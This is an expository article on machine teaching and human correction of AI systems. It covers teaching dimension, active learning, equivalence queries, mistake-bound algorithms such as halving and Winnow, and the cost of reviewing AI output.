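# How few human corrections an AI system needs, and how to choose them

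## What a correction is and why its choice matters

A correction is feedback on something a system has produced. A person marks the output as wrong and usually supplies the right answer. People correct a spam filter when they move a message out of the junk folder, and they correct a coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes software on its own) when they send a change back with comments. AI systems now produce far more than anyone can read, so the people who oversee them need to know how few corrections are enough and which ones to make.

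Much of the theory comes from machine teaching, which Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, define as starting with the model a teacher wants and looking for the data that will produce it. Ordinary machine learning instead starts with data and looks for a good model. Often a teacher who already has the answer can convey it only through examples. Their illustration is a geologist who can sort rocks at a glance but can teach the skill only by picking good rocks to show students. The field's basic measure is the teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, describe as the fewest examples that single out any target in a given set of rules.

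*A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), a position paper from Microsoft Research, uses the same name in a more practical sense, for work that makes the human teacher more productive. It measures success relative to human effort, and the smallest set of examples may not be the one that takes the least effort to provide.

### A cut-off on a line

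The standard example is a learner that labels numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 for every number at or above some cut-off and 0 for every number below it. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3.

The learner is the program that must find the cut-off, and the teacher is whoever supplies numbers labelled with the right answers. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can end up with, here every cut-off from 0 to 1. Each labelled number rules out some of them. If 0.2 is labelled 0, the cut-off must be above 0.2, and if 0.7 is labelled 1, it must be at or below 0.7. The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with all the feedback so far, which in this example is the cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.7. Teaching shrinks the version space until what remains is good enough.

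Suppose a learner is "good enough" when its cut-off is within 0.001 of the true one. If numbers are spread evenly along the line, it gets at most one in a thousand wrong. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of reaching this accuracy.

With random examples, the learner needs about 1,000 labels to locate the cut-off to within about 0.001. The labels place the cut-off only somewhere between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, and *n* random numbers on the line lie on average 1/*n* apart. The figure of 1,000 is rough and not a guarantee, because the chance that 1,000 random numbers all miss the stretch of length 0.001 just below the cut-off is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. With 3,000 numbers it drops to 5%. Most of the labels add no information about the cut-off. For example, once the learner has a 1 at 0.7, a 1 at 0.9 doesn't narrow the gap.

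If the learner chooses which numbers a person labels (active learning), about 10 labels are enough. The learner starts at 0.5, where the label is 1, so the cut-off lies in the lower half. The label at 0.25 is 0, so the cut-off lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the next number to try is 0.375. Every answer halves the version space, so ten answers narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(*m*) + 1 chosen labels can replace *m* random ones, so about 11 can replace 1,000. A better algorithm for random examples would not close this gap, because any method that relies on random examples needs a number of them proportional to 1/error (*Interactive Machine Learning*, 2025).

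A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two labelled examples. The teacher shows 0.2995 with the label 0 and 0.3005 with the label 1, and every cut-off that fits both lies within 0.001 of the true one. The teacher can meet a stricter target by moving the two examples closer together.

| Who chooses the examples | Version space after *n* labels | Labels for an error of 0.001 | Labels for an error of 0.000001 |
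|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | about 1/*n* | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| The learner | 1/2ⁿ | about 10 | about 20 |
| A teacher who knows the answer | as small as the teacher likes | 2 | 2 |

The figure of 2 depends on generous assumptions: the labels contain no mistakes, and the teacher knows the cut-off exactly and can produce a number at any point on the line. A teacher limited to real documents or images can get no closer to the cut-off than the nearest real case.

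The teacher also has to know how the learner turns examples into a rule. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a straight line through the origin. One point on the true line is enough if the learner uses ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting. With ridge regression, a variant that pulls slopes towards zero, the same point produces a line that is too shallow. The teacher can still use a single point, but has to place it far enough off the true line to cancel the pull.

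### How a correction differs from an example

An overseer can correct only the mistakes a learner has already made, while a teacher who gives examples can pick any case.

Suppose the learner's current cut-off is 0.6 and the true one is still 0.3. Its answers are right below 0.3 and from 0.6 upwards, so every error lies in between. The overseer can now use only half of the ideal teaching pair, the answer at 0.3005, and only if the learner has produced it. The learner already answers correctly at 0.2995, so there is nothing to correct there. The choice among the available errors matters a great deal, because correcting the answer at 0.31 rules out every cut-off above 0.31, while correcting the one at 0.59 takes the same effort and rules out almost nothing new.

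In the oldest formal model of this kind of feedback, Dana Angluin's from 1988, the learner proposes a whole rule, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample, a case on which the rule fails. This suits small logical formulas, but nobody can inspect a whole neural network and declare it correct. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) therefore has the learner show only a small random sample of its answers at a time. In one of the paper's examples, the learner is building a family tree of animal species and displays its tree for six of them, including dolphin, whale and zebra. A biologist accepts the tree with a click or fixes a single flaw by saying that dolphin and whale belong in a group without zebra, which is much less work than redrawing the tree.

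Feedback of this sort is no random sample of the task. When a display contains an error, the feedback lands on an error, and when it contains several, the expert picks one for reasons of their own. The usual guarantees for learning assume random examples, so they do not carry over automatically. Dasgupta and Luby prove a replacement. Let each display have *c* parts that the expert could correct, and let |*H*| be the number of hypotheses. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner gets its share of faulty displays down to ε within a number of rounds of order

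(*c*/ε) · log(|*H*|/δ),

even if the expert always picks the least helpful error. In their version of the cut-off example, the expert's choice of errors speeds learning up or slows it down by a factor of up to *c*. The proof also counts an acceptance as information, since it confirms all *c* parts at once. This assumes an expert who never accepts a faulty display, and a tired reviewer does not meet that standard.

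Work on coding agents follows the same pattern. *TellOnce* (2026) uses a simulated user who compares an agent's behaviour with a list of preferences, comments only on what the agent did, and says nothing if nothing is wrong. Compared with 790 judgments by five researchers, the simulated user caught 95% of the cases that needed a correction, and 86% of its corrections were needed. But its comments captured the preference behind the researcher's correction only 67% of the time. In this test, noticing a problem was easier than stating what the person wanted instead.

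People can correct only what an AI system has already done. If an agent has never touched a payments database, nobody can correct how it handles one, though someone could write an example or an instruction in advance. The absence of a correction is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the output was fine or that nobody read it. Only a record of what people read can distinguish the two cases.

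### Corrections made, outputs read, hours spent

The amount of human feedback a system needs can mean the number of corrections, the number of outputs someone must read to find them, or the time this takes. These quantities can differ enormously. For example, once the learner's cut-off has reached 0.301, it makes one error in a thousand answers. An overseer who reads answers at random will read about 1,000 of them, on average, to make one correction. At half a minute per answer, that takes more than eight hours. As the learner improves, each further correction requires more reading.

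Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, define inspecting an answer separately from correcting it. They imagine a large online shop where an AI system answers tens of thousands of customer enquiries a day. An editor, who may be a human expert or a stronger AI system, can inspect any answer and either confirm it or change it. One measure is the share of inspected answers that the editor confirms, where the reading produced no correction. Another is the share of skipped answers that the editor would have changed, which nobody can observe in live use because those answers go unread. The effort of inspection also varies by answer, since a long mathematical derivation takes more of an expert's time than a short factual reply.

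The time each check takes can change the cost of review without changing which errors can be corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main US food-assistance programme, with an AI system flagging suspected errors for a person to check. The main simulation allows five minutes per flag, whether the flag is true or false. Changing this to two and a half or ten minutes changed the costs, but not which errors reviewers could correct or which jurisdictions reached the target. With checks of two and a half minutes, review by risk category alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as review that also used the AI's flags. With ten-minute checks, the median was 4.2 times as much.

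Correcting takes time both to find errors and to repair them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts. When a draft has a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average and repairing it takes *R*, while a missed defect takes *c* minutes to clean up later. Checking saves time only when the share of defective drafts is above κ/(*c* − *R*). With 5 minutes to find a defect, 10 to repair it and 600 to clean up after a missed one, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the worker spends time checking every draft, though most may need no repair. The formula assumes that the chance of still having missed a defect decays exponentially, and Lijo finds that other detection curves change the results. Still, it shows why the number of repairs is a poor measure of the time the worker spends.

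How clearly the output is written also matters. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), mathematicians used GPT-5.4 Pro to construct a counterexample about AdaBoost, a learning algorithm. Reviewing the argument took them longer than producing it with the models, mainly because the models' write-ups had gaps and ambiguities. This is a single case, from a field where checking is unusually demanding.

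Sometimes more feedback means less work. Simard and colleagues describe a person teaching a system to recognize web pages about gardening. The person counts botanical gardens as gardening at first, then later decides against it. With plain yes-or-no labels, the person has to go back and relabel those pages. Giving botanical gardens their own label from the start would not help the learning algorithm, but it would save the teacher hours, because a single change would reclassify all of those pages.

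### The overseer's problem

There are two ways to state the teacher's task as an optimization, and Zhu and colleagues give both. The teacher can fix an acceptable level of error and look for the cheapest teaching that achieves it. Or the teacher can fix a budget *B* and make the error as small as possible:

minimize TeachingRisk subject to TeachingCost ≤ *B*.

Most overseers must choose a limited number of corrections, because their hours are fixed before the system's output arrives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in software, a fleet of agents can produce more patches without increasing the capacity to review them.

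Software firms already face this limit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracks 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. After coding agents arrived, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports figures from a November update covering 655 firms. Developers submitted 35.7% more changes, comments per change rose by 38.6%, and reviews took 58.5% longer once begun. Review labour grew by 43.4%. Comments are only a rough measure of corrections, and Woodruff suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Even so, the number of changes alone would have understated the extra work.

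In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analyze data on more than 100,000 developers. With autonomous agents added to earlier AI tools, the number of code updates rose by 180%, but the number of released products rose by only 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks.

Suppose an overseer has ten hours a week to check a system that produces 20,000 outputs a week. At two minutes each, the overseer can read 300 of them, or 1.5%, and fewer if any need correcting. The overseer has to choose which outputs to read before knowing which contain errors, then choose which errors to fix and how fully to explain each fix, and decide when the system needs no more correction for now. All this work shares the same ten hours, so spending twenty minutes on one correction leaves ten more outputs unread. Reading only suspicious-looking outputs for a week will turn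 up more errors, but it will leave the overseer with no estimate of how many remain in the rest.

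## Calculating the smallest set of examples that teaches a task

Before choosing corrections, an overseer needs some idea of the fewest examples that could teach the task. Goldman and Kearns's teaching dimension gives this minimum for a teacher who knows the right rule and can show any case. It assumes a version-space learner, which treats all hypotheses consistent with the examples so far equally.

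### Teaching sets

Let *H* be the hypothesis class and *t* the target, the hypothesis the teacher wants the learner to end up with. A teaching set for *t* is a set of cases, with the labels *t* gives them, that no other hypothesis in *H* fits. The teaching dimension of *t*, written TD(*t*), is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of the whole class is that of its hardest member:

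TD(*H*) = max TD(*h*) over all *h* in *H*.

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and eleven possible cut-offs, 1 to 11. To teach a cut-off of 9, the teacher must show both that 8 is negative and that 9 is positive. For a cut-off of 11, which makes every number negative, showing that 10 is negative is enough. No cut-off needs more than two examples, so the class has a teaching dimension of 2.

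No finite teaching set exists for a cut-off on a continuous line, because infinitely many cut-offs fit between the two examples, however close together they are. The teaching dimension is therefore infinite. Two examples were enough earlier only because the learner didn't have to find the cut-off exactly.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Each example rules out the hypotheses that disagree with the target on that case. A teaching set is a collection of examples that together rule out every hypothesis except the target. Finding the smallest one is a set-cover problem, where the goal is to choose the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every item. Here the items are the wrong hypotheses, and each possible example corresponds to the set of hypotheses it rules out.

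We can also turn any set-cover problem into a teaching problem. Each set becomes a case, and each item becomes a hypothesis that labels a case 1 if its set contains the item and 0 otherwise. (Items that belong to exactly the same sets count as one.) The target labels every case 0. Showing a case then rules out exactly the hypotheses for the items in its set, so the smallest teaching set corresponds to the smallest cover. Since set cover is NP-hard, finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard too. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every class in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of hypotheses and cases.

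The usual substitute is a greedy method. At each step, the teacher picks the example that rules out the most wrong hypotheses still standing. This can go wrong. Suppose there are six wrong hypotheses and four possible examples:

| Example | Wrong hypotheses it rules out |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| D | 1, 4 |

Examples A and B together are enough. The greedy teacher starts with C because it rules out four possibilities, but then needs both A and B to rule out 3 and 6, so it uses three examples instead of two.

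The greedy method's set can't be much larger than the smallest one, though. Suppose the smallest teaching set has *k* examples and there are *N* wrong hypotheses. Together the *k* examples rule out all *N*, so at least one of them rules out *N*/*k* or more, and the greedy choice rules out at least as many. The same argument applies at every later step. After *s* steps, at most *N*(1 − 1/*k*)ˢ wrong hypotheses are left, and this drops below 1 by the time *s* reaches *k* ln *N*. With *k* = 2 and *N* = 6, the bound guarantees that four examples are enough.

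Greedy teaching still requires listing every hypothesis, which is often impossible. Ten yes/no features allow 59,049 rules of the simple kind described next, and thirty allow about 200 trillion. For classes that large, the teacher has to use the structure of the class.

### A worked example: rules with several requirements

Suppose a system decides whether to pay expense claims, and each claim has ten yes/no features. The correct rule is to pay a claim if it has a receipt, is within the spending limit and is not a duplicate. The other seven features, such as whether the purchase was on a weekend, don't matter.

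A rule of this form is a conjunction, which means a case must meet every requirement in it. The rule can require a yes, require a no or leave the answer open for each of the ten features, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Five examples are enough to identify the right one.

| Receipt | Within limit | Duplicate | Other seven | Answer | Hypotheses ruled out | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
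| yes | yes | no | all no | pay | any with a requirement this claim fails | 1,024 |
| yes | yes | no | all yes | pay | any with a requirement about the other seven | 8 |
| no | yes | no | all no | refuse | any that leaves the receipt open | 4 |
| yes | no | no | all no | refuse | any that leaves the limit open | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | all no | refuse | any that leaves duplicates open | 1 |

The two payable claims agree only on the features that matter. Each refused claim differs from the first payable claim in a single feature, so that feature must be the reason for the refusal. This recipe is simple enough to give people as instructions. The greedy method would also find it here, although that method's guarantee allows up to 55 examples.

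No smaller set works. One wrong hypothesis is that any claim should be paid if it is within the limit and not a duplicate. This differs from the target only on claims whose sole fault is a missing receipt, so the teacher has to show one of those. Each of the other two requirements needs its own refused claim for the same reason, which makes three refusals. For each of the seven features that don't matter, the teacher also has to rule out the hypothesis that it must be a yes and the hypothesis that it must be a no. This takes one payable claim where the feature is a no and another where it is a yes, but the same two claims can cover all seven features.

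In general, with *n* features (two or more) of which *r* matter, the teaching dimension of the target is

min(*n* + 1, *r* + 2).

The first term applies when every feature matters. Only one combination is then payable, so the teacher shows that combination and *n* refusals. Otherwise the count depends only on *r*, so five examples are still enough when three out of 1,000 features matter.

Random claims are far less informative. If every feature is equally likely to be yes or no, half of all claims fail at least two of the three requirements. Once the learner has seen the two payable claims, a refused claim that fails two requirements rules out only the hypotheses that include neither requirement. An overseer can use the two payable claims as corrections only if the system wrongly refused them.

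### Where the teaching dimension misleads

Suppose a machine has *n* components, and at most one of them is faulty. If component 7 is faulty, the teacher only needs to show that one component. If nothing is faulty, the teacher has to show all *n* components, because any one left out might be the faulty one. With 1,000 components, the teaching dimension of the class is 1,000, but the average number of examples needed across its 1,001 hypotheses is just under 2.

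Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) use an abstract version of this case in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* to argue that the measure doesn't fully account for cooperation between teacher and learner. A learner that expects help would assume that a teacher who knew of a fault would have shown it. After being shown one working component, the learner could conclude that nothing is faulty.

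Conjunctions have the same problem in a more extreme form. If the expenses example also included a hypothesis that refuses every claim, the teacher would have to show all 1,024 possible claims to teach it, because for each claim there is a conjunction that pays that claim and no other.

### Learners that reason about the teacher

Recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, makes this kind of reasoning precise. The method sorts the hypotheses into layers:

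1. Find the hypotheses with the smallest teaching sets, and set them aside as the first layer.
2. Work out the teaching sets again for the hypotheses that remain, which now have fewer rivals.
3. Repeat until no hypotheses remain.

The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples needed at any layer. When several hypotheses fit the examples, the learner picks the one from the latest layer, because if the target were in an earlier layer, the teacher would have shown the examples that identify it.

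In the machine example, the first layer contains the *n* hypotheses with a faulty component, each of which can be taught with one example. Only "nothing is faulty" then remains, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, compared with *n* for the ordinary teaching dimension.

For conjunctions it is 2, however many features there are. The first layer is the rule that accepts everything, the second is the rules with one requirement, the third is those with two, and so on. The learner therefore assumes as many requirements as the examples allow. In the expenses example, the two payable claims are now enough, because the learner infers that the three features they share all matter. Only a learner that couldn't make this inference needed the three refusals.

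Preference-based teaching, which Ziyuan Gao and colleagues proposed in 2017, is more general. The learner has an order of preference over hypotheses, which need not come from layers, and the teacher shows enough examples to make the target the most preferred hypothesis that still fits. This also works on the continuous line, where sorting into layers fails because almost no cut-off has a finite teaching set. If the learner prefers the highest cut-off that fits, the teacher can teach a cut-off of 0.3 by showing that 0.3 is positive, since only cut-offs up to 0.3 fit that example.

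These reductions depend on the teacher and learner following the same logic. A learner that reasons unreliably about its teacher needs more examples, and a teacher who doesn't know what the learner infers can mislead it. Suppose a reviewer confirms one randomly chosen component, and the learner takes this to mean that the reviewer knows of no fault anywhere. That conclusion would be sound if the reviewer had inspected the whole machine, but the other 999 components are unchecked.

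### What the rules against collusion forbid

If a teacher and learner can agree on anything in advance, counting examples becomes pointless, because they can agree on a code. Zilles and colleagues describe an obvious one, in which the hypotheses and the cases are numbered and the teacher shows case 12 to mean hypothesis 12. A single example can then teach any hypothesis, but only because the case's number identifies it.

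The most widely used rule against such tricks comes from Goldman and Mathias (1996). It requires that the teacher's examples be correctly labelled and that the learner still reach the target if someone adds more correctly labelled examples. The trick fails this test because if someone adds case 30 with its correct label, the learner can't tell whether the message was 12 or 30. Recursive teaching passes because extra correct labels can only rule out alternatives to the target.

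No-clash teaching, also called non-clashing teaching, uses the fewest examples possible under this rule. Two hypotheses clash if each fits the examples the teacher would use for the other. The teacher must choose examples so that no two hypotheses clash. If two did, their combined examples would require the learner to return both at once. The condition is also sufficient, because the learner can look for a hypothesis that fits everything shown and whose own teaching examples are all among those shown. At most one hypothesis can meet this description, since any two that did would clash.

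Take two outputs, each of which may be good or bad, so that there are four hypotheses. Ordinary and recursive teaching both need two labels. A no-clash teacher needs only one:

| Truth | What the teacher shows |
|---|---|
| both bad | the first is bad |
| first bad, second good | the second is good |
| both good | the first is good |
| first good, second bad | the second is bad |

This meets the formal rule, but nobody would guess the scheme without seeing the table. The Goldman–Mathias rule prevents a teacher from conveying information by leaving examples out, but it still lets the teacher and learner agree on a good deal in advance. Zilles and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted definition of a coding trick. Human reviewers will probably need more examples than the no-clash count, so it is best treated as a lower limit.

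### The link to VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a hypothesis class is. It is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1 because a single number can get either label, but the lower of two numbers can't be positive while the higher is negative. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that, for a class of VC dimension *d*, the best methods need about *d*/ε random examples to get the error down to ε.

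The ordinary teaching dimension can be high even for a class that is easy to learn from random examples, which ought to be easy to teach. For a machine with *n* components, at most one of them faulty, the class of possible faults has a VC dimension of 1 but a teaching dimension of *n*.

Hu, Wu, Li and Wang proved in 2017 that the recursive teaching dimension is at most of order *d*², where *d* is the VC dimension. The constants are large. Mansouri and Zilles (2022), in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*, quote the bound as 39.3752*d*² − 3.6330*d*, or about 150 for *d* = 2. (They withdrew the paper because its main claim was wrong, but this bound comes from the earlier work.) The true value can also be far below *d*. For conjunctions of ten features, the recursive teaching dimension is 2, while the VC dimension is at least 10.

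The recursive teaching dimension can also be larger than *d*, as in a small class devised by the learning theorist Manfred Warmuth. The class has five points arranged in a ring, and each of its ten hypotheses marks two neighbouring points as positive, with or without the point opposite them. The VC dimension is 2, since no three points can take all eight combinations of labels. Yet whichever two points the teacher labels, at least two hypotheses fit, so every hypothesis needs three examples. Mansouri and Zilles report that in other known classes the recursive teaching dimension is 5/3 times the VC dimension. Researchers have conjectured a bound proportional to *d*, but Cai and colleagues still cite the quadratic bound in November 2026.

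The conjecture for no-clash teaching is that the number of examples needed never exceeds *d*. Liu and Li (2026) offer a proof for finite classes in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, but one step assumes that every class of VC dimension *d* contains a hypothesis that *d* examples can single out, and Warmuth's ring is a counterexample to that step. The conjecture may still be true. In October 2026, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) still describe it as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, and they prove it for classes whose hypotheses are neighbourhoods in a planar graph (a network that can be drawn without crossing lines). Each neighbourhood consists of a point and everything directly connected to it. Two examples are always enough for these classes, down from the previous bound of five, but deciding whether a particular class needs two examples or only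 one is NP-hard.

All these measures let the teacher pick from every possible case, whereas an overseer usually has to pick from a system's actual outputs. Sample compression, which is closer to the overseer's situation, means keeping a few cases from a labelled set so that a fixed procedure can recover the labels of all the rest. Cai and colleagues prove that on the order of *d*² log² *d* cases, plus a short string of extra information, are always enough. The best previous general bound was exponential in *d*. An AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously. Only about *d* log *d* of the retained cases need labels, which matters if people have to supply the labels. The theorem limits how many cases to keep but not how long it takes to find them, and the compressor has to know every label before it chooses.

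### Learners that optimize

Most practical learners choose a single hypothesis instead of keeping a version space. They pick the one that minimizes a score combining errors on the examples with a penalty on large weights, called a regularizer. Liu and Zhu worked out teaching dimensions for three standard methods that work this way: ridge regression, which predicts numbers, and support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression, which sort cases into two classes. All three are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

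These learners can need fewer examples because they have a built-in rule for choosing among hypotheses that fit the examples. On the continuous line, a version-space learner can never narrow the possibilities to one cut-off. An SVM picks the cut-off midway between the nearest positive and negative examples, so the teacher needs only two examples, one on each side of the target at equal distances. The regularizer plays the same role as the order of preference in preference-based teaching, and the teacher can rely on it because it is part of the algorithm.

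With ridge regression, as in the earlier straight-line example, the teacher can place a single point off the true line to cancel the regularizer's pull. Given one feature *x*, regularization strength λ and a single example (*x*, *y*), the learner learns the slope *xy*/(*x*² + λ). For a target slope of 2 and a λ of 1, the teacher can use the point (1, 4).

One example is also enough with a thousand features. The teacher points the example in the same direction as the target weights, and the regularizer sets the weights to zero in all other directions. Without a regularizer, the learner would need at least a thousand examples, because each example determines the weights in only one direction.

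For SVMs and logistic regression, the smallest number of examples depends on whether the teacher wants the learner to get the exact weights or only to make the right decisions. In the table, **w** is the vector of target weights, ‖**w**‖ is its length, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The intercept is a constant that the learner adds to its weighted sum.

| | Exact weights, no intercept | Exact weights, with intercept | Right decisions, without / with intercept |
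|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | does not apply |
| SVM | ⌈λ‖**w**‖²⌉ | 2⌈λ‖**w**‖²/2⌉ | 1 / 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖**w**‖²/τ⌉ | 2⌈λ‖**w**‖²/(2τ)⌉ | 1 / 2 |

The constant τ is the largest value of *u*/(1 + eᵘ), about 0.278. For the SVM and logistic regression, the middle column is exact only up to rounding. If λ‖**w**‖² is 4 and there is no intercept, the SVM needs four examples and logistic regression needs fifteen. The regularizer pulls the weights towards zero, and each example can counter only a limited amount of that pull, so larger weights and stronger regularizers require more examples. The numbers in the last column are so small because scaling all the weights up or down doesn't change any decision.

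The four examples for the SVM can all be copies of one example. Repeating an example gives it extra weight in a learner that adds up errors, as an SVM does, but adds nothing for a version-space learner.

These results assume a teacher who knows λ and the learning algorithm exactly and can invent any example. In the ridge case, the teacher also gives a false label of 4 at *x* = 1, where the correct value is 2. An overseer who only gives true corrections can't do this. Liu and Zhu also leave aside the case where the teacher must choose from a fixed pool of examples, as someone reviewing a system's output usually must.

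### When examples differ in cost

Some examples take more of the teacher's time than others, which a simple count leaves out. The greedy method can account for this by picking the example that rules out the most hypotheses per minute of the teacher's time, and the total time still stays within a factor of about ln *N* of the minimum.

Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, builds effort into the objective from the start:

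minimize loss(learner after teaching) + effort(examples).

The teaching dimension is the special case in which every example takes the same effort, and that effort is small enough that the teacher should always teach the exact target. Other measures of effort lead to different teaching sets. For a learner that struggles to tell similar cases apart, the effort might be *c* divided by the gap between the two examples on either side of a cut-off. The best gap is then *c*. With *c* = 0.01 and a cut-off of 0.3, the teacher should show 0.295 and 0.305, even though a closer pair would locate the cut-off more precisely.

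Sometimes the best choice is to show the learner no examples. In another of Zhu's examples, a learner has to decide which of two overlapping bell curves is the true one, and the teacher can only show values between −1 and 1. If each example carries a penalty of 0.1 on the scale Zhu uses for the loss, the best teaching set is the value −1 shown twice. If the penalty is 0.5 or more, the teacher should show nothing and leave the learner undecided.

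## Estimating how many corrections a deployed model will need

The teaching dimension assumes that a teacher picks the cases in advance. Once a model is in use, people correct whatever they notice it getting wrong, and they may not notice the most useful errors. The number of corrections the model needs depends on how it revises its hypothesis and on which errors people report.

### Propose, reject, revise

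*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a hypothesis that gives an answer for every possible case, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample with the right answer. After a counterexample, the learner revises its hypothesis and proposes again.

In Angluin's illustration, the learner has to work out when one poker hand beats another. It proposes that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. One valid counterexample the teacher can give is a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks, which shows that a pair doesn't always win. Another is a hand with no pair that wins with a high queen, which shows that a pair isn't always needed.

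*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) applies the equivalence-query model to deployed AI systems. A developer releases a language model, users flag particular responses, and the developer updates the language model and releases it again. In this setting, the process can also end before the language model is exactly right, if the current version is good enough for its users.

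### Halving the possibilities

If the learner can propose any rule, it can use the halving algorithm, which decides each case by a majority vote of the hypotheses in the version space. When the majority is wrong, every hypothesis that voted with it is eliminated, which is at least half of the version space. A learner that starts with *N* hypotheses therefore makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes.

The expenses example had 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Since log₂ 59,049 is about 15.8, the halving algorithm needs at most 15 corrections.

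A simpler method needs fewer corrections. Kanade's lecture notes *Mistake-Bounded Learning* describe an elimination algorithm that starts by requiring both a yes and a no for each of the ten features, so it refuses every claim. When an overseer points out a claim it should have paid, the algorithm drops every requirement that the claim fails. The first correction removes 10 of the 20 requirements, and each later one removes at least one more, so 11 corrections are always enough. The algorithm never drops a real requirement, so it never pays a claim it should refuse.

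In the expenses example, three requirements are genuine. After the first correction, seven false requirements remain, so the learner needs at most eight corrections in all. It needs only two if the second wrongly refused claim differs from the first on all seven irrelevant features, as the two payable claims in the teaching set do.

Elimination can need many corrections when there are many irrelevant features. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced an algorithm called Winnow for this situation. For expense claims, Winnow treats each possible answer, such as "no receipt", as a possible reason to refuse, so ten yes-or-no features give 20 possible reasons. Every reason starts with a weight of 1. The learner refuses a claim if the weights of the reasons present add up to at least half the total number of possible reasons. If it wrongly pays a claim,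 it doubles the weights of the reasons present in that claim. If it wrongly refuses one, it sets the weights of the reasons present in that claim to zero. If *r* of the *m* possible reasons are genuine, Winnow makes at most 2*r* log₂ *m* + 2 mistakes.

| Method | Most corrections needed, 10 features | Most corrections needed, 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 15 | 1,584 |
| Elimination | 8 | 998 |
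| Winnow | 27 | 67 |
| For comparison: examples in the smallest teaching set | 5 | 5 |

The table assumes that three features matter, though the learner doesn't know this. Halving does badly with 1,000 features because it allows for rules with any number of requirements. If the learner knew that exactly three features mattered, about 1.3 billion rules would remain and the halving bound would be 30.

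These bounds limit the total number of corrections, but Littlestone points out that they hold for any order of cases, so they can't show when the mistakes will happen. An expenses system might run for two years before someone submits the unusual claim that exposes its last false requirement.

They also leave out the reading needed to find the errors. Angluin suggests that an expert who can't certify a whole hypothesis should test it on random cases instead. For a learner that makes at most *B* mistakes, Kanade shows that the expert can stop when one version gets

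(1/ε) · ln(*B*/δ)

random cases in a row right. The error rate is then below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With *B* = 11, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this means 540 correct answers in a row. In the worst case, each version fails just before it reaches 540, and the overseer reads nearly 6,000 outputs to make 11 corrections.

### Which errors people report

In many systems, the learner is limited in what it can propose. Braverman and colleagues note that developers usually update a model by changing its parameters within a fixed architecture, so every new version belongs to the same hypothesis class. A majority vote over hypotheses in that class may fall outside it. Take three rankings of A, B and C: ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so no ranking agrees with the majority on all three pairs.

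When the learner must guess from within its class, the choice of counterexample can greatly affect how many corrections it needs. Suppose exactly one of a machine's 1,000 components is faulty, and the learner must name it. This is the class of single-point concepts, in which each hypothesis labels one point positive and all the others negative. A wrong guess mislabels two components, the one the learner named and the one that is actually faulty. A hostile teacher always says that the named component is fine. Each reply rules out only one hypothesis, so the teacher can force 999 corrections, or *n* − 1 for *n* components.

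If the teacher picks one of the two errors at random, each correction has a 50% chance of revealing the fault. The learner then needs at most two corrections on average, however many components there are.

A teacher can have the first effect without being hostile. A reviewer who checks only the components the system flags will keep reporting false alarms and never find the fault it missed.

A learner that could propose "nothing is faulty" would need just one correction, because the only possible counterexample is the faulty component. The elimination algorithm benefits in the same way from starting with a rule that refuses every claim. If the learner can propose only rules that pay at least one claim, an argument by Angluin shows that a hostile teacher can force at least 1,023 corrections, compared with 11 for the elimination algorithm. Each time, the teacher picks a claim that the proposed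 rule would pay and says it should be refused, which eliminates at most one of the 1,024 rules that pay exactly one claim.

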